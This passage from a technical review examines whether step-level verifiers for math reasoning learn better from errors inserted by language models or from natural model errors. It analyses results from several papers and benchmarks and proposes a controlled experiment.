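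The model's starting point probably matters most. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a small set of weights added to a model that had learned from error-free solutions. This produced no significant improvement, and the weakest settings made the model worse. Fine-tuning all the weights worked, but it used as much text as the original training. By comparison, Wu and colleagues trained on at most about 41 million tokens, based on their reported settings. Ye and colleagues conclude that developers should include errors and corrections in pretraining.

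The type of error may matter almost as much. A model that names a quantity too early can detect the mistake by looking back for the quantity's inputs, and it discards the name before computing anything. To correct a wrong sum such as 106,252, it has to redo the addition correctly.

Uniform placement alone cannot explain the failure in the Berkeley experiment, since Ye and colleagues also insert errors with equal probability at every step. But they insert errors at up to half of the steps, and each step has only a limited number of quantities to name, so their models probably saw nearly every kind of premature step many times. The models also learned to solve and to check at the same time, so they had no settled habits to overcome.

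It is also unclear whether the higher accuracy comes from correction. At an error probability of 20%, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Those corrections could account for the 14-point gain on the hardest problems, but so could better first attempts. *RetrySQL* (2025) applied the idea to writing database queries. Training with errors and corrections raised the number of correct queries, and the model's predictions were less certain while it was making a mistake than after it had corrected it. This suggests that the model learns to correct itself, but the difference in certainty does not by itself show that corrections produced the gain.

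### Later attempts

No direct reply to Wu and colleagues appears to have been published by October 2026. Their finding agrees with one that Kumar and colleagues reported in 2024. According to *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Kumar and colleagues found that supervised training can teach a model to correct the errors of the model it started from but not its own. Training changes a model's mistakes, so even natural errors collected beforehand can differ from the ones the trained model makes.

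Reinforcement learning with inserted errors does not automatically teach a model to correct its own mistakes. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), models trained this way learned to ignore errors placed earlier in a conversation. When the errors appeared in the model's own earlier turns, one common training method gave 43% higher accuracy with inserted errors than without them. But the gains did not necessarily carry over to models correcting themselves over several turns.

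Transfer in the opposite direction looks easier. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), after a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to judge its own solutions, it recovered from mistakes GPT-4.1 had inserted into partial solutions much more often than the original model or a version trained only to write solutions. This result does not show how often the model repairs its natural errors partway through a solution.

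Training on corrections of natural errors would match both content and context. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes a small pilot of this with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, as part of a method in which a model learns from text it generates itself. A teacher with access to the correct solution wrote continuations from the point of error, and the researchers kept only those that passed a check. Training made the model better at predicting held-out corrections, but after 48 updates, all three versions trained on corrections recovered from errors less often than the version without this training. The pilot had only 125 questions for the smaller model and 102 for the larger one, with 25 and 20 of them held out for testing, so more data might still help.

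## Verifiers trained on inserted errors, tested on real solutions

Wu and colleagues' models had to notice their own mistakes. A step verifier usually judges another model's solutions, so it is less likely to share the mistakes it is looking for, and training on inserted errors has a better chance of working. Two projects tested verifiers on ordinary model-written solutions. Li and colleagues trained theirs on errors that a language model had inserted, and Pisano and Navigli added moves from planning puzzles to existing training data.

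### Six verifiers for six kinds of error

FG-PRM consists of six separate PRMs, one for each kind of error that Llama-3-70B inserted into the training solutions. After each step, each PRM gives a score between 0 and 1, and a low score means that the step probably contains that PRM's kind of error. The score of a whole solution is the sum of the logarithms,

R = Σ_t Σ_i log p_t(i),

where p_t(i) is the score that PRM t gives to step i. (The printed definition makes p_t the probability that the error is present, which would reward mistakes, but the paper's worked example only makes sense the other way round.) If a solution has five steps and all thirty scores are 0.95, the total is −1.5. If one of the thirty falls to 0.07, the total is −4.1. Li and colleagues write that the length of a solution does not affect the result, but ten clean steps at 0.95 would total −3.1, about the same as a five-step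 solution with one score of 0.2.

They first tested whether each PRM detects the kind of error it was trained to find, using inserted errors held back from training. The table reports ordinary precision (the share of flagged steps that contain the error) and recall (the share of steps with the error that the verifier flags). ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) was given a prompt but no training for the task.

| Kind of error | FG-PRM precision | FG-PRM recall | FG-PRM F1 | ChatGPT precision | ChatGPT recall |
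|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | 0.428 | 0.571 | 0.488 | 0.403 | 0.440 |
| Logical inconsistency | 0.513 | 0.597 | 0.549 | 0.488 | 0.600 |
| Instruction inconsistency | 0.528 | 0.560 | 0.529 | 0.450 | 0.460 |
| Calculation error | 0.413 | 0.546 | 0.398 | 0.424 | 0.541 |
| Factual inconsistency | 0.403 | 0.462 | 0.422 | 0.412 | 0.477 |
| Fabrication | 0.589 | 0.635 | 0.608 | 0.890 | 0.920 |

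FG-PRM's average F1 is 0.499, slightly below ChatGPT's 0.513. ChatGPT leads because it finds almost every fabrication, which fits the suspicion that fabrications such as the made-up Dr. Sophia Patel are easy to spot without any mathematics. FG-PRM's F1 of 0.398 for calculation errors must be wrong if its precision and recall are correct, because F1 always lies between the two. They imply an F1 of about 0.47, level with ChatGPT's.

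These scores are low for errors of exactly the kind that FG-PRM saw in training, and they may still be inflated. Each source solution has about 15 corrupted versions, so if Li and colleagues split the data by example rather than by problem, most test problems also appeared in training with a different error.

The second test used the natural ChatGPT solutions, 50 for each kind of error. On context inconsistencies, FG-PRM scored 0.526, slightly higher than on the inserted ones. An ordinary PRM, trained on a smaller set of human-labelled solutions, scored 0.394 on the natural errors and 0.399 on the inserted ones. The other kinds of error followed a similar pattern in both tests. FG-PRM did better than ChatGPT and Claude-3-haiku on context and logical inconsistencies, and slightly worse on factual inconsistencies and fabrications.

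FG-PRM seems to do no worse on natural errors than on inserted ones, but this test measures whether it can find an error that is known to be there. It gives little idea of how FG-PRM would do on an ordinary batch of solutions, because Li and colleagues chose natural solutions that each contained the kind of error under test, and precision depends heavily on how common an error is. Suppose a verifier flags 55% of the steps with a given error and 10% of all other steps. If every solution has seven steps and one of them has the error, the verifier's F1 is 0.51. If only one solution in ten contains the error, one step in seventy has it, and the same verifier's F1 falls to 0.13 because nearly all its flags are false alarms.

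The comparison with ChatGPT is also skewed, because ChatGPT judged natural solutions it had written itself, and models tend to miss their own mistakes. The labels are a smaller concern. An earlier version of the paper reports that three graduate students produced them with 79% mutual agreement, which is weaker than a kappa of 0.79 because it doesn't correct for chance agreement.

The paper's showcase example, a solution about the surface area of a box, would count as a failure in ProcessBench because FG-PRM missed the first error. The solution has a wrong product in step 6 and a wrongly rewritten sum in step 7. Li and colleagues use it to show that FG-PRM gave step 7 a score of 0.07 for logical inconsistency, while a single PRM trained on the same data gave it 0.80. But FG-PRM gave step 6, a plain slip in multiplication, a score of 0.87.

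### Choosing among 64 solutions

In the other test on real solutions, Llama-3-70B wrote 64 solutions to each problem and the verifier picked one, which counted as correct if its final answer was right. Most of the verifiers in the next table start from LongFormer, a small language model from 2020 built to read long texts.

| How the answer was chosen | Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
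| Majority vote | None | 88% | 48% |
| One PRM | Smaller human-labelled set | 89% | 53% |
| One PRM | Natural solutions with Monte Carlo labels, from Math-Shepherd | 91% | 54% |
| One PRM | Inserted errors, labelled only right or wrong | 89% | 54% |
| One verifier with seven labels (six kinds of error and "no error") | Inserted errors, labelled by kind | 90% | 54% |
| Six PRMs (FG-PRM) | Inserted errors, labelled by kind | 94% | 57% |

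FG-PRM comes first, including when the verifiers start from the larger Llama-3-8B, where it scores 93% and 58%. The verifier in the fourth row was trained on the same inserted errors, but without labels for the kind of error. It does about as well as the PRM trained on the smaller human-labelled set, so the supply of inserted errors alone does not explain FG-PRM's lead.

The kinds of error alone do not explain the gain either, since the single verifier with seven labels also scored only 54% on MATH. Li and colleagues found that this verifier was biased towards "no error", because only a sixth of the examples contain any given kind of error and few steps in each solution are wrong. The gain seems to come from splitting the job among six PRMs. Part of it may come simply from combining several models, but six verifiers that scored only whole solutions did little better than one (89% and 53%,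 against 88% and 51%), which suggests that combining models is not enough without step labels. A direct control would be to train six PRMs on the same data with plain right-or-wrong labels and add up their scores.

Li and colleagues also removed one PRM at a time from the Llama-3-8B version. Without the PRM for calculation errors, accuracy on MATH fell from 58% to 53%, no better than a single PRM trained on human labels. Without the one for fabrications, it fell to 56%. They conclude that even rare kinds of error are worth training on. But the six drops on MATH add up to 19 points, almost twice FG-PRM's lead over majority vote, so they don't measure how much each kind contributes. The test may also be small. If it used the 100 problems Li and colleagues sampled from each test set, a two-point drop is two problems.

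They also claim that FG-PRM uses training data more efficiently, because it learned from 12,000 examples and still beat a PRM trained on 400,000 Math-Shepherd solutions, which scored 90% and 56%. But the latter PRM started from a different model, Mistral-7B, and scored each solution by its worst step instead of a sum. Oddly, going from 12,000 to 400,000 Math-Shepherd examples, with a stronger base model, changed accuracy by only one or two points. Perhaps the extra data did not help, or perhaps choosing among 64 solutions does not distinguish verifiers well. Zheng and colleagues make the second criticism of this kind of test in general. A verifier can pick a right answer without locating the errors in the wrong solutions, and the results depend on which model wrote the candidates. Swapping Llama-3-70B for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the writer raised FG-PRM's accuracy on MATH from 58% to 64%, a larger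 gain than FG-PRM's lead over any PRM in the table.

### Planning puzzles and mathematical solutions

Pisano and Navigli used the harder test, first-error F1 on ProcessBench, whose solutions contain only natural errors. They trained PRMs on PRM800K or Math-Shepherd, then trained them again on the same data plus an equal amount from PDDL2PRM, their set of graded moves in planning puzzles. They also further trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the strongest existing PRM of its size, on the puzzles. The table gives the average over the four problem sets.

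| Starting model and training data | F1 without puzzles | F1 with puzzles | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd | 30.4 | 44.0 | 13.6 | 44.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM800K | 46.9 | 49.3 | 2.4 | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | 60.6 | 62.9 | 2.3 | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 73.6 | 0.1 | 0.1% |

Pisano and Navigli report an average improvement of 13.4%, which is the mean of the last column. The average gain is 4.6 points, or 1.6 without the Math-Shepherd row. The puzzles helped more when the original verifier was worse.

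The average also hides where the gains fall. The next table breaks them down by problem set, in points of F1.

| Starting model and training data | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd | +4.3 | +16.7 | +17.6 | +15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM800K | +10.3 | +3.3 | −2.3 | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | +6.9 | +3.2 | +0.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

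The two PRMs trained on human labels gain mostly on grade-school problems, where the improvement looks real. The Qwen version found the first error in 67.6% of erroneous GSM8K solutions, up from 58.0%, while still passing about 90% of the correct ones. On Omni-MATH it found hardly any more errors (50.6%, up from 49.7%) and passed fewer correct solutions (52.7%, down from 57.3%).

The large gains for the Math-Shepherd version need a different interpretation, because training on the puzzles made the verifier stricter. Before that training, it found 4.0% of first errors on Omni-MATH and passed 96.7% of correct solutions, so it approved nearly everything. Afterwards it found 13.6% and passed 79.7%. First-error F1 tripled, from 7.6 to 23.2, because F1 is low when either accuracy is low. But the plain average of the two accuracies fell from 50.4 to 46.7, and it also fell slightly on OlympiadBench.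 On the hardest problems, the verifier lost more accuracy on correct solutions than it gained on errors. A higher threshold for passing a step might have had much the same effect without the extra training. Ruling this out would require choosing the best threshold for each verifier separately, on a different set of natural solutions.

The experiment also doesn't control for the amount of data. PRM800K supplied about 350,000 examples after filtering and Math-Shepherd about 400,000, and the mixed sets are twice as large. Adding the same number of natural solutions instead might have helped as much or more.

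### What the puzzles teach by themselves

Pisano and Navigli also trained a PRM on the puzzles alone. The table compares it with the other versions built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. "Rooms" is a puzzle type they kept out of training, in which an agent must switch off lights while the doors break behind it.

| Training data | Puzzles of familiar kinds | Rooms | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles only | 91.3 | 84.0 | 18.4 |
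| PRM800K only | 54.6 | 25.7 | 60.6 |
| PRM800K and puzzles | 90.8 | 80.7 | 62.9 |
| Math-Shepherd only | 2.9 | 0.0 | 30.4 |
| Math-Shepherd and puzzles | 89.3 | 89.6 | 44.0 |

The PRM trained only on puzzles did very well on artificial errors, even in an unfamiliar puzzle, and very badly on natural errors in mathematics. On GSM8K it accepted only 9.3% of the correct solutions. This is the widest gap between the two kinds of test for any verifier here, but the change of subject and writing style must account for much of it, since the PRM had never been trained to judge an ordinary solution. The PRM trained on human-labelled mathematics transferred better to puzzles, scoring 54.6 on ones it had never seen.

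Puzzles seem to help most when a PRM has already seen some natural text. Their benefit was also larger outside mathematics. MR-Ben tests error-finding in six subjects, and puzzles raised the average F1 on its five non-mathematics sections from 27.6 to 33.5 for Qwen with PRM800K and from 25.9 to 35.7 for Llama with PRM800K. Even Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which gained nothing on ProcessBench, rose from 28.2 to 31.8, because it had been trained only on mathematics and had more to learn in other subjects.

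Pisano and Navigli then read 100 cases from several tests and models to see what had changed. They report that PRMs trained with puzzles were better at catching solutions that set the problem up wrongly, through an invalid assumption, a bad simplification or a constraint the problem did not state. In one MATH problem about arrangements, the solution treats the objects as three fixed blocks and so leaves out every arrangement in which the types alternate. After this step, the Llama PRM trained without puzzles kept giving high scores, while the scores from the one trained with puzzles dropped sharply. They suggest that training on puzzles teaches a verifier to check whether an action's preconditions hold, and that this skill carries over to prose.

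If that is right, it matters a good deal, because step-local corruption rarely produces wrongly set-up problems. But the evidence is thin, since Pisano and Navigli give two examples and no counts. A verifier that has become stricter in general will also score bad set-ups lower, so one would need to check that the same verifier does not mark down unusual set-ups that are correct.

### Human labels and Monte Carlo labels

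Zheng and colleagues tested five public PRMs on ProcessBench, and the average first-error F1 ranged from 26.6 to 42.1. Their own PRM, trained on PRM800K, scored 56.5. They conclude that the result raises concerns about the "data synthesis methodologies" behind existing PRMs, though they are sometimes taken to have shown that synthetic training data fail on real solutions.

But only the labels in those data were synthetic. Math-Shepherd and the two RLHFlow PRMs, which roughly follow its method, learned from solutions that models wrote, with labels from Monte Carlo completions. The other two PRMs came from Skywork, which disclosed no details of its training, according to Pisano and Navigli. None of the three PRMs with known methods learned from inserted errors, so the result doesn't show how well training on inserted errors works. It compares human with automatic labels on natural mistakes,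 but only roughly, because the PRMs started from different models.

Other experiments hold the starting model fixed and reach similar results. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K and on a larger set with Monte Carlo labels, using hard labels in one version of the larger set and soft labels in another. Both Monte Carlo versions were significantly worse than the PRM800K version at locating errors on ProcessBench, despite the extra data. In Pisano and Navigli's experiments, training on PRM800K gave a score of 60.6 and training on Math-Shepherd gave 30.4, with the same starting model, the same training method and roughly the same number of examples.

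The Math-Shepherd version may fail because of its training labels. Hard Monte Carlo labels mark many wrong steps as correct, and on Omni-MATH this version passed almost everything, while the PRM800K version found half of the first errors. But the two datasets also contain solutions from different models, and PRM800K's mistakes are probably more instructive because most of them had fooled an earlier PRM.

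PRMs trained on automatic labels can outperform those trained on human labels. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 73.5, far ahead of every PRM trained on PRM800K in these comparisons, though it comes from the same work as the poor Monte Carlo results. Its developers combined Monte Carlo labels with a language model's judgement of each step, and trained on a large private dataset. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a PRM on the PRM800K solutions to distil a language model's ability to judge steps. The PRM then beat the language-model judge on ProcessBench, by 8 points of F1 on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench, and its rate of finding the first error in erroneous Omni-MATH solutions was 15 percentage points higher. Developers who cannot afford human labels can either insert errors or label natural errors with better automatic methods, and the second approach has produced better results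 on ProcessBench so far.

Small choices in training also move these scores by several points. Zheng and colleagues trained their PRM800K model as a classifier with two labels, right and wrong. Pisano and Navigli used the same starting model and dataset but trained theirs to predict a number, which let them keep neutral as a middle value. Their model scored 60.6, compared with 56.5 for the classifier. This gap is larger than the 2.3 points Pisano and Navigli gained from the puzzles. When they trained both kinds of model themselves from Llama-3.1-8B, predicting a number was better by only 1.6 points, so some of the gap between the two laboratories probably comes from other details.

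### What a clean comparison needs

The comparisons above do not establish whether natural or inserted errors make better training data, because each also changes something else.

| Comparison | What differs besides the source of wrong steps |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: inserted errors against Math-Shepherd solutions, one LongFormer PRM each | Problems, reliability of labels, possibly the amount of data |
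| Pisano and Navigli: PRM800K with and without puzzles | Amount of data, subject, style of writing |
| Pisano and Navigli: PRM800K against Math-Shepherd | Nothing inserted on either side; the labels and the solution writers differ |
| Zheng and colleagues: PRM800K against public PRMs | Nothing known to be inserted on either side; starting model, data and labels differ |

The first row is the closest to a direct test, and the results are nearly tied, at 89% against 91% on GSM8K and 54% each on MATH. The inserted errors had nearly certain labels, while the natural ones had noisy Monte Carlo labels. Inserted errors may therefore be as good as natural ones, or they may be worse but have benefited from better labels. Li and colleagues count 12,000 examples on each side, but they generated 12,000 inserted errors for each of the two problem sets, so the inserted side may have had twice as many.

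*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) compares PRMs trained on datasets of similar size. Its own PRM, which learns to identify types of error before it scores a step, does best on three tests. However, the baselines have different starting models and a mix of human, automatic and combined labels, so the comparison doesn't show which factor made its PRM better.

A better experiment could start from natural solutions in which experts have marked the first error. Suppose a model solves the counting problem by finding 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, and then goes wrong by adding them to get 41. The first two steps are correct, so a language model can write a different wrong third step to follow them, such as "7 numbers are multiples of both". The two examples now share a problem, an opening and a position, and differ only in the wrong step. Four training sets of equal size would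 then be enough:

1. natural wrong steps after their own openings
2. inserted wrong steps after the same openings
3. inserted wrong steps at random places in correct solutions to the same problems
4. a mixture of the first and third sets

If the first set gives a better verifier than the second, the content of the natural errors must be the reason. If the second beats the third, the location of errors matters, as one would expect, since the models of Wu and colleagues had trouble with errors on steps that were hard for them. The fourth set would show whether a developer can replace some natural errors with inserted ones without any loss. A further set with inserted errors added to all the natural ones would be closer to what Pisano and Navigli did, but would need a control with an equal number of extra natural errors.

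A model should write the correct solutions for the third set, or the verifier may learn to tell textbook prose from model prose. All the sets need the same correct steps, and all the solutions should stop at the first error so that later steps don't affect the results. Experts should check the inserted steps as carefully as the natural ones, because some inserted "errors" are correct. Where the mathematics is simple enough, the researchers could also run Wu and colleagues' check and count how many of the natural wrong steps the inserting program can reproduce.

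Experiments should also vary the amount of training data. Chi and Wang trained PRMs on inserted errors in logic problems and used them to rerank answers. The average score was 0.528 with the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, 0.545 after 5,000 examples and 0.591 after 20,000. Most of the gain came after the first 5,000 examples, so a comparison at that size could have made inserted errors look less useful than they were. Their errors are narrower than natural mistakes in mathematics. More than half of the 20,000 confuse logical connectives, such as "or" with "and", or "one or the other but not both" with "if and only if".

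The researchers would test the verifiers on natural solutions by models that wrote none of the training errors, and choose each verifier's threshold on a separate set. They would report accuracy on erroneous and correct solutions alongside F1, since F1 can rise when a verifier only becomes stricter or more lenient. They would also need to train each verifier several times. The Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench has only 241 correct solutions, and if a verifier's accuracy is near 50% on both correct and erroneous solutions, sampling error alone gives its F1 a standard error of nearly 2 points. Comparing two verifiers on the same solutions is somewhat more precise, but the 1.6-point loss that Pisano and Navigli found on Omni-MATH could still be due to chance.

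Comparing equal numbers of examples also favours natural errors, because it ignores what each kind costs to obtain. By Li and colleagues' estimate, a commercial model could insert 12,000 errors for a little over $400, whereas 12,000 expert labels would take at least 3,200 hours at Hard2Verify's labelling pace. A developer with a fixed budget would want a second comparison at equal cost, which could include far more inserted errors.

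## How verifiers score on inserted-error tests and on natural-error tests

Labeling effort matters for tests as well as for training data. ProcessBench's expert labels took a lot of work and do not give the type of each error. For PRMBench and EIC-Math, a language model inserted errors of chosen types, so these tests can report a separate score for each type.

### PRMBench

For *PRMBench*, researchers at Fudan University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Soochow University took solutions from PRM800K in which every step was correct. They then prompted GPT-4o to rewrite each solution, and sometimes the question, to insert one of eight classes of error. A ninth class contains alternative correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview and tests whether a verifier rejects an unfamiliar method. The test has 6,216 cases with an average of 13.4 steps, 2.1 of them wrong.

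The score is a weighted combination of two F1 scores, one for detecting wrong steps and one for recognising correct steps. The researchers chose the weights to separate the models as much as possible, and the published figures are consistent with equal weights. For Skywork-PRM-7B, Pisano and Navigli report 40.9 on wrong steps and 89.2 on correct ones, which average 65.1.

| What the edited solution contains | 14 PRMs | 4 closed models | People |
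|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary steps | 50.5 | 64.6 | 80.2 |
| Reasoning that returns to an earlier step | 52.9 | 62.0 | 81.7 |
| A claim that contradicts established fact | 61.5 | 72.4 | 84.8 |
| Steps that contradict each other | 58.1 | 68.6 | 85.0 |
| A theorem used where it does not apply | 56.3 | 70.4 | 81.3 |
| A false claim made with great confidence | 64.2 | 70.7 | 86.1 |
| A missing premise or condition | 54.4 | 61.6 | 81.6 |
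| A statement subtly altered to look right | 59.5 | 65.6 | 82.1 |
| No error (another correct solution) | 95.3 | 99.3 | 96.2 |

A score near 50 is very poor, because a verifier that accepts every step scores about 46. About 84% of the steps are correct, so that verifier has an F1 of about 91 on correct steps and 0 on wrong ones. The Math-Shepherd PRM scored 47.0.

PRMs do worst on unnecessary and circular steps, but these steps can be true, and training a PRM to detect false steps does not train it to reject true ones. Among the other errors, both PRMs and closed models do worst on missing premises, the error type closest to a natural omission.

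Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o1-mini had the best overall score among the models, 68.8, though the researchers ran o1-mini on only 394 cases. Three volunteers with bachelor's degrees scored 83.8 on the 450 cases they judged. PRMs caught errors more often when the errors came late in a solution, while the closed models did about equally well at every position.

Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged more than 92% of the edits correct. If the rest are similar, up to about 500 cases have a questionable edit. In one published case, the problem is to find the product (1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8). The first seven steps reduce it correctly to a product of sines. The inserted error is a detour through the formula for a sum of sines, and steps 8 to 15 are all labeled wrong. But the formula in step 9 is correct, and the first false calculation is in step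 12, which takes the sine of π/4 to be 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost credit for accepting step 9.

The last step of that case reads, "Therefore, the mistake didn't change the value of x", and its label is "correct". GPT-4o could refer to the mistake because it had just inserted it. A model that had made the mistake without noticing would not write this.

### EIC-Math

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that made FG-PRM, introduced EIC-Math in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 insert one error into one step of each correct solution. The dataset has 1,800 cases, 100 for each of nine error types in each of two sets of word problems, GSM8K and MathQA. Three people checked 180 cases and found that 92.5% met the instructions.

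The test's four tasks are to determine whether a solution contains an error, find the first wrong step, name the type of error, and correct the solution. The score for each task is plain accuracy. The next table gives averages for six general models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

| Type of error | Noticed an error | Found the step | Named the type | Corrected it | Average |
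|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 35.0% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 18.8% | 26.3% |
| Missing step | 55.7% | 32.0% | 2.9% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
| Invented statement | 60.9% | 40.8% | 43.3% | 37.2% | 45.6% |
| All nine types | 53.2% | 33.7% | 21.5% | 32.8% | 35.3% |

Calculation errors were the hardest to detect overall, even for GPT-4, which averaged 60.6% on them and 76.2% across all types. A model has to redo the calculation to detect this type of error, but it can recognise an invented statement by comparing it with the question.

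The 2.9% for missing steps measures how often models classified these errors correctly, and is weak evidence of whether a verifier would reject a solution with an omission. Models noticed and corrected missing steps about as often as the average error, but usually misnamed them. In 348 attempts on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 named a missing step correctly 4 times and called it a calculation error 132 times. Deleting a necessary step usually makes a later number wrong, so the model may have noticed that number rather than the omission.

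These accuracies come only from wrong solutions, so a model could score 100% on the first task by rejecting everything. When asked to find the wrong step, LLaMA-2-7B flagged an error in 91.4% of the GSM8K solutions but found the step in only 18.4%. Li and colleagues also ran a smaller test with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. With a prompt that asked only for a verdict, LLaMA-2-7B had an F1 of 0.667, the same score a model gets by passing every solution. GPT-4 scored 0.672 on GSM8K with this prompt and 0.875 when it also had to explain its verdict.

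In two other experiments, the format of the test affected the results. Telling GPT-3.5 the type of error raised its accuracy at finding the wrong step in GSM8K solutions from 14.7% to 29.4%. Models also detected and corrected errors more often when the solution stopped at the wrong step, apparently because later steps confused them.

GPT-4 found the wrong step in 84.3% of the GSM8K cases. On PaLM 2's natural errors in BIG-Bench Mistake's arithmetic task, its accuracy was at most 44%. The gap could mean that inserted errors are easier to find, but the problems, prompts and versions of GPT-4 also differ.

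### The same verifiers on both kinds of test

Comparing several verifiers on PRMBench and ProcessBench gives better evidence. Most of the newer scores in the next table come from *GPRM*, in which Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested their own verifier against many others. Each ProcessBench score is the average first-error F1 over the benchmark's four problem sets.

| Verifier | Form | PRMBench (inserted) | ProcessBench (natural) |
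|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | PRM | 47.0 | 31.5 |
| Llemma-PRM800K-7B | PRM | 52.0 | 38.4 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | PRM | 54.2 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | Critic | 57.4 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM | 58.3 | 56.5 |
| ReasonEval-7B | PRM | 60.1 | 41.0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic | 63.6 | 71.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 65.1 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 65.5 | 73.5 |
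| GPT-4o | Critic | 66.8 | 61.9 |
| R-PRM-7B-DPO | PRM that writes an analysis | 66.8 | 70.4 |
| GenPRM-7B | PRM that writes an analysis | 67.4 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 68.2 | 78.3 |
| o1-mini | Critic | 68.8 | 87.9 |
| GPRM-4B | PRM that writes an analysis | 73.9 | 74.3 |

Skywork-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B score almost the same on PRMBench but 31.4 points apart on ProcessBench. Skywork's verifier may have learned to detect inserted errors while Qwen's learned to detect natural ones. There are other possible explanations, and the published figures allow a rough check of some of them.

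The two benchmarks use different problems. PRMBench uses MATH problems, because PRM800K does, while half of ProcessBench is at Olympiad level. But on the MATH part of ProcessBench alone, Pisano and Navigli report scores of 53.6 for Skywork's PRM and 77.6 for Qwen's, which is still a gap of 24 points.

The two benchmarks also use different metrics. PRMBench scores individual steps, while on ProcessBench a single false alarm can make a verifier fail a whole solution. A verifier that often raises false alarms therefore loses little on PRMBench and a lot on ProcessBench. If PRMBench pools all the steps when it calculates its two F1 scores, it follows from those scores that Skywork's PRM accepts about 89% of correct steps and catches about 40% of wrong ones, while Qwen's accepts about 95% and catches about 31%.

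If the two verifiers behaved the same way on nine-step solutions where any error occurs at step 5, and judged each step independently, they would score as follows.

| | Skywork-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions passed | 0.89⁹ = 35% | 0.95⁹ = 63% |
| First errors found | 0.89⁴ × 0.40 = 25% | 0.95⁴ × 0.31 = 25% |
| First-error F1 | 29 | 36 |
| Actual first-error F1 on OlympiadBench | 22.9 | 67.5 |

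The change of metric would therefore produce a gap of about 7 points, far less than the observed gap. Most of the difference arises because Qwen's PRM does much better on natural errors than expected from its PRMBench score. It found the exact first error in 55.7% of the wrong OlympiadBench solutions.

This still does not show that inserted errors differ from natural ones in a way that matters. *PRMBench* labels some true steps as wrong, such as the sine formula, and a good verifier should accept them. Qwen's PRM may also suit ProcessBench well because several of the same people developed both. The Skywork score is uncertain too. *PRMBench* gives Skywork's PRM 65.1 in its main results but 36.2 in an analysis of bias, where the model accepts only 30.1% of correct steps. The two scores probably come from different thresholds, and a threshold that suits one benchmark may not suit the other.

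The disagreement also seems smaller across all 15 verifiers. Their rankings on the two tests have a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means the same order. Both tests separate weak verifiers from strong ones, but PRMBench is much less useful for comparing the strong ones. The eight verifiers that score between 63.6 and 68.8 on it range from 42.1 to 87.9 on ProcessBench.

Pisano and Navigli exclude verifiers trained on PRM800K from their PRMBench results because the test reuses PRM800K's solutions. The two PRMs in the table whose names include PRM800K score only 52.0 and 58.3, so the overlap did not help them much.

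GPRM-4B has the opposite profile from Qwen's PRMs. It leads PRMBench by 5 points but only ties with GenPRM-7B on ProcessBench, where o1-mini is far ahead of both. Zhang and colleagues first trained it on solutions from OpenMathInstruct-2, a public training set, after inserting errors and having a stronger model write an analysis of each step. They then used reinforcement learning on difficult examples from PRM800K.

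After the first stage, GPRM-4B already scored 72.9 on PRMBench and 72.3 on ProcessBench. Training on inserted errors may therefore have helped it more on a test of inserted errors. But its 72.3 on natural errors is close to the 73.5 of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and far higher than the scores of the PRMs that Pisano and Navigli trained on human labels and puzzles. The stronger model's written analyses in its training data probably explain much of this result, since they show how to check a step as well as how to label it. GPRM also reads the steps that follow the one it is judging, which ordinary PRMs do not.

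### Natural errors on harder problems

Scores on natural errors also vary widely between tests. The next table gives the first-error F1 scores of four verifiers on the four parts of ProcessBench and on Hard2Verify.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 16.4 |
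| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 8.4 |

The larger Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 on ProcessBench as a whole but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Difficulty is only one reason for the drop, since Hard2Verify also has solutions by stronger models, more proofs and a stricter standard for justification. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an identity held in general but proved it at a single point. The annotators rejected the step under this standard, while Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted it without mentioning the gap.

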